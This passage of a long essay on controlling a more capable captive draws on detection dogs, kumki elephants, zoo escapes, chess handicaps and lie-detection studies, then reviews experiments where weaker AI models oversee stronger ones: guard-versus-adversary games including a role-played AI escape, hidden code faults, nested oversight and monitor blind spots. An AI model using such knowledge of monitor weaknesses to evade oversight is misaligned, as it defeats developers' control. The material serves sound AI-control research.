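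Whether such a helper is worth having depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Being wrong three times in four is a good result for a keeper choosing which parcels to open, but a poor justification for strip-searching someone at a music festival. Sydney Criminal Lawyers also link the dogs to the deaths of several young people who took large amounts of drugs at once, some when they saw the dogs and others before arriving.

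Trials with planted scents can measure misses as well as false alarms. *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 working explosives-detection dog teams at three American sites, one of them a prison. The certification standard it used requires a team to find 90% of the explosives with false alerts below 10%. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day met it. The best found 88%, with 6% false alerts, while two thirds of the teams found half or less. The standard may be unusually strict, and many teams rarely get to train with some of the explosives.

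Two details of that trial should worry a keeper more than the averages. At one site the experimenters filled the parcels with packing material and taped them shut, as a bomber presumably would. The teams found one of the explosives in only 5% of attempts on the first day, and in 67% the next day, after some experience. Many handlers said they had always practised with open boxes. The dogs also gave the most false alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags, which trainers use to label and store practice explosives, so some dogs had probably learned to recognise a training exercise.

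### The handlers and the red paper

The trials above treat the dog and its handler as one unit. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit, a former dog handler, and her colleagues Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer studied how much of an alert comes from the handler. They took 18 law-enforcement teams, all certified to detect drugs, explosives or both, to a church that was unlikely ever to have contained either.

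Each team searched four rooms twice, for five minutes at a time, which made 144 searches. No room contained a target scent, so every alert was false. The experimenters told the handlers that any room might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked the location of one. One room had nothing added, one had red paper, one had hidden sausages and tennis balls to attract the dogs, and one had red paper marking where the sausages and balls were hidden. Observers who did not know which room was which recorded every alert the handlers called.

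The handlers called 225 alerts, and only 21 of the 144 searches were clean. Eight of those 21 came from one team that made no mistakes. According to AviationPros' *Inside Airport Security Blog*, handlers called an alert at red paper alone in 32 of 36 searches, at paper marking a sausage in 30 of 36, and at an unmarked sausage in only 17. The paper, which meant something only to the handlers, had a larger effect than the sausage, which only the dogs could smell.

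The paper had a clearer effect on where the alerts came than on their average number, which hardly differed between rooms. That may be because the handlers expected to find something in every room. The experiment had no group of handlers who expected to find nothing, so it can't show how much expectation raises the total.

The study also can't show how the handlers' belief affected the result. A handler may cue the dog without meaning to, by slowing down or staring near the paper, or may call an alert that the dog never gave. The owner of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, gave unintended cues with his posture. Nobody filmed the searches, and in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, Ensminger and Papet (2011) find that curious. UC Davis Health (2011) reports that Lit wanted someone to repeat the study on video.

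Ensminger and Papet mainly object that the rooms may not have been clean. To convince the handlers, an experimenter had carried bags of marijuana and about 170 grams of gunpowder into each room at the start of the day and briefly set them down by the door. Many trainers use ten grams or less, so some smell may have lingered. Lit's team had anticipated this objection, noting that no dog alerted where the containers had stood. Lingering smell could explain some of the 225 alerts, but not why they clustered at the red paper.

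The closest follow-up is *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020), which filmed 59 teams, 20 of them professional and the rest amateurs who compete in scent-detection sports. Each team searched two areas with one hidden scent each and then an empty one. About half the handlers knew that there were exactly two scents, and the others did not know how many there were. Among the amateurs, the uninformed handlers searched the empty area 69 seconds longer, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Not knowing the number of scents did not increase false alerts among either professionals or amateurs. Another experiment, summarised in K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is your K9 Nose Work dog working you* (2014), found only a slight, statistically insignificant rise in false alerts when handlers expected a scent.

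These results limit Lit's finding without overturning it. Telling a handler nothing is a much weaker influence than falsely telling him that drugs are under the red paper, and in DeChant's survey the two groups reported similar expectations about the last area. The false-alert rate was still high, at 40% for the professionals in the empty area. When a professional team missed a scent, the dog had typically sniffed at it for about nine seconds longer than at a comparable spot, which suggests that the dog had noticed something and the handler had not understood.

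A helper that takes cues from its keeper adds less than it seems to. Suppose an officer's hunches are right one time in ten, and an independent dog alerts on 70% of cars with drugs and 10% of those without. An alert then raises the chance of drugs from 10% to 44%. Suppose a second dog alerts in half of all searches because its handler is suspicious, and otherwise behaves like the first. It will alert on 85% of the cars with drugs and 55% of those without, so an alert raises the chance only to about 15%. Yet the second dog finds more drugs than the first, so a police force that counts only finds will prefer it. The second dog is also less independent of the officer, and both will tend to miss drugs where the officer suspects nothing.

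An easy way to stop handlers from cueing their dogs is to not tell them where the target is. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, a 2026 trial with explosives dogs, the handlers did not know which box held the target and stood with their backs to the dog until a light showed whether the dog was right. Police and prison officers can't easily work like that, because they usually have a reason for searching one car or cell and not another. They also can't avoid cues by giving the dog to a stranger. When researchers changed the handlers of nine dogs in *You Are Not My Handler!*, the dogs became more distracted and missed more targets, and three did not work for the second handler at all.

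### Elephants that hold elephants

Indian forest departments use trained elephants, called *kumkis*, to capture wild ones that raid crops or kill people. The kumkis provide strength that no group of people has, such as the strength to push a wild bull elephant into a truck.

Project Elephant's *Trumpet* (2023), a journal of India's environment ministry, describes how trained elephants called kumkis help capture wild ones. Two to four kumkis, each with a rider called a mahout, approach the wild elephant and back away when it charges. Once it tires, they stand shoulder to shoulder with it and nudge it into submission, and a mahout climbs down to tie its hind legs. Foresters now usually dart the elephant first, but it may travel a long way before the drug works, so they still need kumkis to track, steady and load it. India Today's *Four Kumki elephants help capture injured wild tusker in Tamil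 Nadu* reports that four kumkis struggled for hours to control a tusker too badly injured to sedate.

A kumki has to remain bold enough to face a wild bull while obeying a man it could easily kill, so trainers try to preserve its wild traits. They confine it in a small stockade and reward it for obeying, and after about a month the mahout begins taking it near wild herds. Project Elephant warns that an elephant trained by force may later turn on its mahout. Some kumkis were once captured wild elephants themselves. The Hindu reported that in 2019 foresters in Tamil Nadu caught a crop-raider called Chinna Thambi for the second time, with the help of a kumki named Kaleem. Four years later, *Trumpet* printed a photograph of a kumki called Chinnathambi, presumably the same animal, with its mahout.

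The clearest case of keepers using a tamed animal to control a strong captive of the same species is that of mahouts and their elephants. Mahouts trust a tame elephant as strong as the captive because they have had years of daily contact with it and have a long record of its behaviour. The proposal for AI monitoring instead bases trust on the monitor's weakness.

The evidence of success is mostly anecdotal. Kaleem and other kumkis in Tamil Nadu have taken part in more than 100 operations, but Project Elephant gives no rate of success or injury, and it still calls for a national database of kumkis. Written by two retired heads of the state's forest service, it states that using kumkis ensures that a capture causes no stress or trauma, which is hard to believe of every operation. According to National Geographic, a captured tusker called Maharaj died with shattered tusks and injuries to his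 eyes and legs, though it is unclear what part, if any, the kumkis played.

Capture doesn't guarantee containment either. In April 2023 foresters in Kerala used kumkis (trained elephants) to help catch Arikomban, an elephant blamed for 11 deaths, and moved him about 100 kilometres to a tiger reserve. No one had built anything to keep him there. Roundglass Sustain's *Long-term Plans Key to Addressing Kerala's Human-elephant Conflict* reports that he walked about 25 kilometres to the nearest town. In June a team in Tamil Nadu needed two darts and three kumkis to catch him again.

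### Orangutans, moats and unlocked doors

Zookeepers are far more intelligent than their animals, the reverse of the usual capability gap, yet animals still sometimes escape. In 1968 the orangutans at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, kept turning up outside their enclosure. The head keeper, Jerry Stones, assumed that his staff were leaving a door open and was ready to fire someone. Then he saw an orangutan, Fu Manchu, climb down some air vents into a dry moat, pull back the edge of a furnace-room door and slip the latch with a piece of wire. Fu Manchu had been hiding the wire in his mouth, bent to fit between his lip and gum.

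Stones's first guess was reasonable, because keepers do sometimes leave doors open. Claims Journal (2013) reports that in 2013 a zebra at the National Zoo in Washington went through an unlocked gate and badly injured its keeper, which the zoo attributed to human error. But keepers also tend to write down "human error" when they can't imagine how an animal got out.

In the summer of 1985, an orangutan called Ken Allen climbed out of his enclosure at San Diego Zoo three times and walked around looking at the other animals. Staff could not see how he did it. He reportedly behaved himself when keepers were watching, so some of them dressed as tourists, but by most accounts this did not fool him. The zoo then hired rock climbers to find every hold in the walls and reportedly spent about $40,000 removing them. The climbers had a skill the keepers lacked, and the zoo needed it only once to restrict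 him in a lasting way.

A restriction of this kind works until keepers have an animal it doesn't suit. HuffPost (2007) recounts that a water moat at Rotterdam Zoo had contained gorillas for years before one called Bokito jumped it in 2007 and attacked a visitor. According to Security Management's *Sneaky Sea Lions and Humbolt Penguin Houdinis*, an Andean bear named Ben pulled at the steel mesh of his enclosure in St. Louis in 2023 until a cable gave way. Zoo experts then favoured moving him to a zoo with a moat.

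Such stories don't show how often enclosures fail. The Washington Post searched 130 years of news reports and found 134 escapes from zoo grounds, 17 of them by monkeys and apes, according to BBC Science Focus' *The greatest zoo escapes in history*. Primates topped the list, but the count isn't adjusted for how many of each animal zoos hold, and newspapers probably miss less dramatic escapes. It also leaves out animals that get out of an enclosure but stay inside the zoo, as Fu Manchu and Ken Allen did.

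None of these animals could study the whole system and plan against it. Ken Allen could find a foothold and perhaps notice who was watching, but he couldn't learn the staff rota or arrange for help outside. The explosives trials have a similar limit, because the people who hid the samples were following a test plan, not trying to beat the dogs. Even so, a strip of packing tape and some office supplies were enough to make nearly every team fail on the first day.

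## Experiments on human teams, tools and handicaps against a stronger opponent

Chess is about the closest thing to a controlled test of amplification and restriction. Unlike the dogs in the trials, chess players always face an opponent who is trying to beat them, and Elo ratings give a fair idea of how much stronger that opponent is. Organisers have also tried most of the ways a keeper might think of to help the weaker side, including more players, expert advice, computers, extra time and a better starting position.

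### Crowds against a champion

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played a game over the internet against a crowd, called the World, that chose its moves by vote. Anyone could vote, and more than 50,000 people took part. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move, and the World had 18 hours to discuss its reply and vote. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a voting crowd in 1996, and Microsoft, the host, worried that this game would be a farce too, so it recruited four strong teenage players to recommend moves and gave the voters a forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said he had never spent so long analysing a game.

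One of the four advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, did a lot to make the crowd strong. She kept a tree of analysis that collected the forum's suggestions and refutations, many of them checked by computer, and much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The World played rather like one strong player with an enormous research staff, following her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including two where the other three advisers all agreed on a different move.

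This also meant that the crowd repeated Krush's mistakes. Computers later proved that the position after the 50th move was a draw with best play. On the 54th, Krush recommended giving up a pawn, while another adviser suggested a queen move that would have held the draw. The voters followed Krush and lost. The crowd's procedures had other weaknesses. Kasparov admitted afterwards that he had been reading the forum, much as the prisoners at Sagan kept a log of their guards, and Microsoft had to throw out one vote because of ballot stuffing.

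A later crowd of Chess.com users did better, drawing with the world number one, Magnus Carlsen, in 2025 (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The pieces started in a random arrangement, so memorised openings were no help, and five coaches advised the crowd. Each side had 24 hours a move, according to LatestLY (2025), and Chess.com had expected Carlsen to win comfortably. The crowd cast 508,000 votes in 32 moves, or about 16,000 a move, so only about one in nine of the people who signed up voted on a typical move.

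It nearly lost on move five, when 35% of the voters chose a move that would have given away a piece for nothing. The sound alternative won by only 700 votes. The players later became more organised. They listed tempting bad moves in advance, tried to agree on answers to Carlsen's likely replies, and kept asking how he could win if they didn't collapse. It probably helped that they were content with a draw. A keeper is in the same position, since he only has to avoid losing to the captive.

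The size of the crowd doesn't explain the tie. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. Carlsen had also drawn with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11. Counting this tie and the games against Karpov and Kasparov, these crowds drew two of six games and won none.

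In theory, voting greatly improves a crowd's choices if each voter is more likely than not to be right. If 50,000 people choose independently between two moves, and each has a 51% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time. But if that chance drops to 49%, the majority will be wrong just as often. When a bad move looks attractive, many voters make the same mistake, so counting more votes doesn't help. Both crowds depended on someone explaining what was wrong with such a move before the vote closed.

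### Two amateurs with three computers

ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) reports that the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, 5.5–0.5 in a six-game match in June 2005. Taken at face value, that score puts Hydra about 400 Elo points ahead of him. Earlier that month, two Hydra machines had entered a tournament in freestyle chess, in which players may use any help, including computers and other people. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both were eliminated early.

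The winners, who called themselves ZackS, were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with American ratings of 1685 and 1381. Many people had assumed that a grandmaster was playing under the name. A grandmaster needs at least 2500 on the international scale, so the pair were roughly 800 points or more below the grandmasters in the field, many of whom also had computers. In the final they beat one of those grandmasters, Vladimir Dobrov, and his partner.

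Their own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), describes three ordinary computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father. They usually picked two or three candidate moves, from experience or because the programs agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones across several programs. They knew how each program tended to misjudge positions, especially when it would stop calculating just before something important happened. In the decisive game they rejected the move that nearly every program preferred, because another seemed to make Dobrov's only sensible plan more awkward. Stephen had also tried the opening in hundreds of practice games.

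The computers supplied most of the playing strength, but the other finalists had computers too. ZackS seems to have made up for the 800 points with a better method for using them. One tournament is weak evidence for this, especially when the explanation comes from the winners. A team running Hydra also won the next event.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers far more games. It compares 850 performances from all eight main freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008 with about as many by unaided computers, judging both with a later, stronger program. Human-computer teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched that program's choices. They took slightly less than half of the top places when ranked by the average size of their mistakes. People probably added something in those years, but how much depends on the measure.

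### How the human contribution ran out

By 2014, human-computer teams had only a small advantage over engines playing alone. Arno Nickel (2014), the tournament director, reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the teams led the engines 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 rounds, which corresponds to about 40 Elo points. The teams had won 24 games and lost 13, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten. They had also played White more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Against one private engine on powerful hardware, they only broke even.

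People still helped by comparing engines that disagreed and by steering towards positions that a particular opponent handled badly. But they took time to operate the programs, entered moves wrongly and misread what the programs showed. In one game a player missed a winning attack because he trusted his engines, which rated it as a draw. His opponent had seen the danger because another engine had found it while he waited.

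In 2017 an engine won a major freestyle tournament outright, and the best human-computer team came third. Software now even decides which engine to trust, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

Correspondence chess, in which players may use engines and think for days, shows how little humans can now add to engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) covers the world championship that ended that year after more than two years of play. Apart from a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited almost everything, only one of the 120 games was decisive. The champion, Jon Edwards, won two games, one because of the clerical error and the other against the forfeiting player. He spent thousands of hours trying to win another game, which he drew. Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes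 how he could still beat strong opponents only a few years earlier by finding moves that their engines could not find. He thinks the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring in blocked positions.

Some of those draws are due to chess itself. If both sides play well enough, neither can win, and extra ability stops mattering, as it did in Engels and colleagues' counting game. Two correspondence players with equally good engines would draw even if one of them had excellent ideas of his own. Still, ZackS had won with almost the same software as everyone else, and by 2022 the best specialists in the world could hardly win that way.

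Over the same period, the gap between engines and people grew. Hydra was perhaps 400 points ahead of a leading grandmaster in 2005. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* gives ratings of over 3600 for the best engines and 2833 for Carlsen, a gap of around 800 points. The comparison is loose because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. A human partner helped a lot when the gap was smaller, but hardly at all once it had grown.

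The engine is still a superb amplifier, since a beginner who copies its moves can hold a world champion to at least a draw, but human judgement no longer improves on its play. A keeper in this position can still win, but only through helpers whose decisions he can't improve or usefully check. He therefore needs to be right that they are on his side, which chess players never have to worry about with their engines.

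### Taking pieces away from the stronger side

The chess equivalent of restriction is playing at odds, where the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Since 2024, volunteers have run versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero that play at odds against strong humans. Most of the results below come from three of the project's own reports: Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) gives the scores for Benjamin and Caruana. In blitz games, each side has a few minutes.

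| When | Leela starts without | Human side | Human's time | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | a knight | David Navara, grandmaster | mostly blitz | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | a knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | mostly or partly blitz | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | a knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | a knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 0.5–8.5 |
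| February–December 2025 | a rook | grandmasters from the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14.5–44.5 |
| November 2025 | a rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | its queen, against an opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 20–14 |

Xiong's win was an exception. The organiser, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, had offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games, and several grandmasters failed before Xiong did it. The runner-up lost 32–25.

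From games like these, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess its engine would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2600 if it started without a knight, and about 2400 if it started without a rook. If the engine's full strength is 3600, a knight offsets roughly 1,000 rating points and a rook 1,200. Without the handicap, a player 1,000 points behind would expect to score about 1 point in 317 games. These figures are approximate, partly because Leela was probably below full strength, playing almost instantly on a home computer and sometimes in a dozen games at once.

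A handicap helps the weaker player much less when that player has little time to exploit it. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2321 in the slow games and 2909 in blitz. The missing rook therefore offset nearly 1,300 rating points when people had ninety minutes, but only about 700 when they had three. A developer who restricts a model but gives its human overseers only a few seconds for each decision may likewise get much less benefit from the restriction.

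The value of a handicap also falls as the stronger side adapts. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings and faced Leela with the same handicap nine months apart. Navara won 7–3, but Liang lost 4.5–9.5 after the volunteers gave Leela a network trained specially for playing with a piece missing. That is a swing of about 280 rating points, though two short matches can't measure it precisely. This is unwelcome for a keeper because the engine got better at playing from behind against fallible people without needing to become much better at ordinary chess.

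These games also test the hopeful view that a keeper who sets the starting position has an overwhelming advantage. The players in Jerusalem lost 18 of their 31 games and won five, even though they had plenty of time, prize money to play for and an extra rook, which should win easily. For decades, nearly everyone had assumed that a master couldn't lose with an extra rook. The players rarely made obvious blunders, but Leela kept the positions so complicated that they eventually overlooked something, and a few smaller errors then lost them the game. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

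So a favourable starting position is enough only if the advantage is large, and people overestimate how much a given handicap is worth. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and was surprised to lose again, 9.5–4.5, when it gave up a rook. Even without its queen, Leela beats most elite players when each side has one minute for the whole game, but the best of them come out ahead with one extra second a move.

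The people who did well used their advantage to make the game simpler. Benjamin won his first two games by locking the pawns into closed, symmetrical formations, a long-standing weakness of engines, according to VnExpress. The winners in Jerusalem exchanged pieces to reach endgames where an extra piece was decisive. Xiong credited his many one-minute practice games against the version without a queen. A keeper who starts ahead should presumably do the same, using the lead to remove more of the captive's options and practising against it where a loss does little harm.

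### What chess leaves out

Leela can't hide its pieces or put its missing rook back, but a captive hides its moves and may undermine the rules meant to hold it, as El Chapo did by paying his guards. Chess players also know they are in a game, while a guard may work for years without seeing an escape attempt. Keepers therefore need to recognise deception and stay alert when nothing is happening, and psychologists have measured how well people do both.

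*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, the same figure that Wright and colleagues report. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Those with professional experience, such as police officers, were no more accurate.

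Adding judges and taking a vote makes that bias worse. If 101 people judge independently with these success rates, the majority will believe about 99% of true statements but catch only about 27% of lies. Its overall accuracy rises to about 63%, so a keeper who looked only at that figure would think the panel was better than a single judge, although it misses far more of the lies he cares about catching.

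Discussion seems to work better than voting. In *Group discussion improves lie detection*, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley (2015) had groups of three discuss each statement before deciding whether it was a lie. In their first experiment, groups were right about 62% of the time, compared with 54% for individuals, and pooling individual votes did not produce the same gain. Krush's forum had a similar advantage over a simple ballot. But 62% is still poor, and the liars in such experiments rarely have much practice or much at stake.

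People also miss things because they are rare. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and more than one in four after that. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects, as a baggage screener looks for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. The officers playing Scrabble at Whitemoor had even less reason to expect anything to happen.

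This is a problem for audits, because the one bad action in 1,700 that auditors faced in the earlier example is far rarer than the targets in Wolfe's experiment. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets afterwards. An AI developer could give its auditors similar practice by planting bad actions for them to find. The planted actions would have to look real, or the auditors might learn to spot the exercise, as some of the explosives dogs apparently did.

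### When a person and an AI do better than either alone

One reason to pair a human watcher with an AI system is that the AI doesn't get bored. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, as auditing does.

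When people were better than the AI, the pair usually beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on telling bird species apart, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. This is probably because people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI, while people who know less overrule it at the wrong moments. In freestyle chess, adding a person to the AI went from improving the result to making it worse in about ten years.

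In most of those experiments, the person and the AI judged the same case. Dividing the work can turn out better, as it did in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, software marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for risk. The riskiest scans went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Results published in 2025 show that the radiologists using the software found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in a control group of almost the same size, and did 44% fewer readings. A follow-up in 2026 found slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the group with the software, 1.55 per thousand women against 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance.

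This is close to what developers propose for AI, because a monitor decided where people looked. The targets were also rare, at about six cancers per thousand women. It is probably the best evidence that such an arrangement can work on a large scale. But unlike a tumour, a capable model might learn what the software looks for.

Relying on such a helper may also make people worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of these patients before the introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may account for some of the fall.

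## Experiments in which weaker AI models oversee stronger ones

When a model produces more work than people can read, its developer has to rely on other models for most of the oversight. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones, mostly by having them judge the stronger models or play against them.

### Four games between guards and adversaries

Besides the counting game, Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play four games that look more like oversight. The models played both roles, the guard and the adversary trying to get past it. The researchers measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then fitted lines to see how much a model's rating in each role rose with general ability. A slope of 2 means that a model with 100 more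 points of general ability has 200 more points in that role.

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which sixth player is secretly killing them off. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers, who are the guards, improved faster.
- In Debate, the guard judges a three-round debate between two other models. Stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On one of the four sets of questions, ability made little difference to either side.
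- In the coding game, the adversary hides a fault in a program and the guard looks for it. Adversaries gained more from ability, though they started so far behind that even the strongest hardly won more than half their games against the weakest guards.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens over five simulated months. Guards improved with ability and adversaries did not, perhaps because strong and weak models tried much the same strategies.

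Guards gained more in three of the four games, and the exception is the one closest to a developer's actual problem. Stronger adversaries won that game more often because more of their faults worked, but their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

Only the counting game produced the full curve that Engels and colleagues had predicted. For the estimates below, they assumed that skill in the four oversight games never levels off.

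### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight splits a large capability gap into smaller ones by having each overseer check the next, more capable one. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose that both roles gain one game point for each point of general ability, and that a guard rates $A$ points above an adversary of the same general ability. If $n$ equal steps span a general gap of $G$ points, the chance of success is

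$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(G/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

With a gap of 1,200 points and a guard's advantage of 800, a single step succeeds about 9% of the time. Two steps raise that to 58%, and seven steps, the best number, to 83%. But if the game gives the guard no advantage, splitting the gap lowers the success rate. At a gap of 400 points, for example, it falls from 9.1% with one step to 5.8% with two. Nesting therefore helps keepers almost only when they have already found a game that favours guards.

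Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines and the best number of steps for each game to estimate how often guards would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates are 13.5% for Mafia, 51.7% for Debate, 10.0% for the coding game and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. All four rates fall as the gap widens. They are low even in games where guards gain more from ability, presumably because the guards start so far behind.

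They also consider how long control would last if a developer had to repeat the exercise with each new system. If each round has a chance $p$ of failing, one failure is permanent, and rounds come at intervals of $\tau$, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau$$

A 10% risk every quarter gives a half-life of about 6.6 quarters, or 20 months. Cutting the risk to 1% extends the half-life to 69 quarters, or about 17 years. Doubling the time between rounds doubles the half-life. The formula assumes a constant risk. If the risk rose from 10% to 20% to 30% in successive quarters, the chance of keeping control would fall to about 50% after three quarters.

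The success estimates are too uncertain to use as forecasts. The 14 models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so the researchers could not observe a gap of 400 points. Chatbot Arena is also a crude measure of ability, since its scores partly reflect which answers people like. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The adversaries were told to play a part, and a model that can talk its way out of a story may not be able to carry out a real escape. The researchers also measured single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent, although a mistake at one step could easily make a mistake at the next more likely. The slopes are probably more useful than the percentages, because they could help a keeper decide which kinds of contest to choose.

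### Whether a monitor's shortfall is one of ability

Ratings like these treat a guard's failures as a lack of skill, which suggests using a more capable guard. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tests whether lack of skill is the cause. In the experiment, an assistant serving several customers states a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and a monitor has to decide whether the detail belongs to someone else.

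Sometimes nobody could tell. If the leaked address looks like any other address, a single record contains no sign of the leak. Xu makes this precise with a limit on every monitor that sees only one record:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,TV$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean records passed. $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how different leaks look from clean records. It ranges from 0, when they look identical, to 1, when they never look alike. When $TV$ is 0, no monitor, however capable, can do better than chance.

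A perfect score is possible at 1, because the leaked detail is the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type where an address should be, and a 20-line program catches every case. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu found no sign that the more capable models came closer to the limit, though with only nine models, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

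Adding one sentence to the instructions, which told the monitor to ask whether the value was of the right kind, raised the average score of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The sentence made no difference where the leaks were invisible, as the limit requires. Xu can't explain the remaining 16 points, so some of the shortfall may still come from a lack of ability.

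Keepers need more evidence to detect invisible leaks. They can rerun the same request after changing only another customer's data, and if the answer changes, it must depend on that data. The table gives the monitors' average balanced accuracy with and without a rule specifying what to compare. In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run.

| What the monitor had | No rule | With the rule |
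|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true detail | 68.2% | 100% |

The models' imagined second runs were useless because the models mostly repeated the value they had just read. Their guesses matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four possible values.

However, the keeper has to know what to compare. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors told to react to any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged three quarters of the clean traffic. The method was less consistent at detecting whether an assistant merely agrees with its user, with scores ranging from 50% to 100% depending on the model. The experiment therefore supports trying better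 instructions and evidence first, at least for faults that someone has already thought of.

### A different model instead of a stronger one

A keeper might also do better with a checker that makes different mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and then ran the answer through a second model. They measured the probability the second model assigned to each word, without asking it for an opinion, on the theory that a model that doesn't share the error should assign lower probability to a wrong answer.

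The method's score was how often the checker gave a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the average was 0.73, compared with about 0.6 for the answering model's own uncertainty. How much more accurate the checker was than the answering model made no detectable difference. The best results came from pairs of models of equal size but from different families, which suggests that a different training history was more useful than greater strength.

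On trivia questions, by contrast, checkers with a large lead in accuracy averaged 0.78 and those with a small lead averaged 0.59, probably because a wrong fact isn't surprising to a model that hasn't learned the right one. One pair of almost equally accurate models scored worse than chance.

Models of equal size weren't always equally capable, either. In one of the best MMLU pairs, the checker answered 72% of the questions correctly and the other model 56%. Gorbett and Jana never used a checker that was less accurate than the model it checked, so their results support using a peer as the checker, but a developer with one very strong model has no peer available.

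As in Xu's experiment, the result depended heavily on how the keeper used a model. When Gorbett and Jana asked the checkers whether an MMLU answer was right, the checkers scored 0.52, while a measure of the same checkers' surprise scored 0.75.

### Errors that models share

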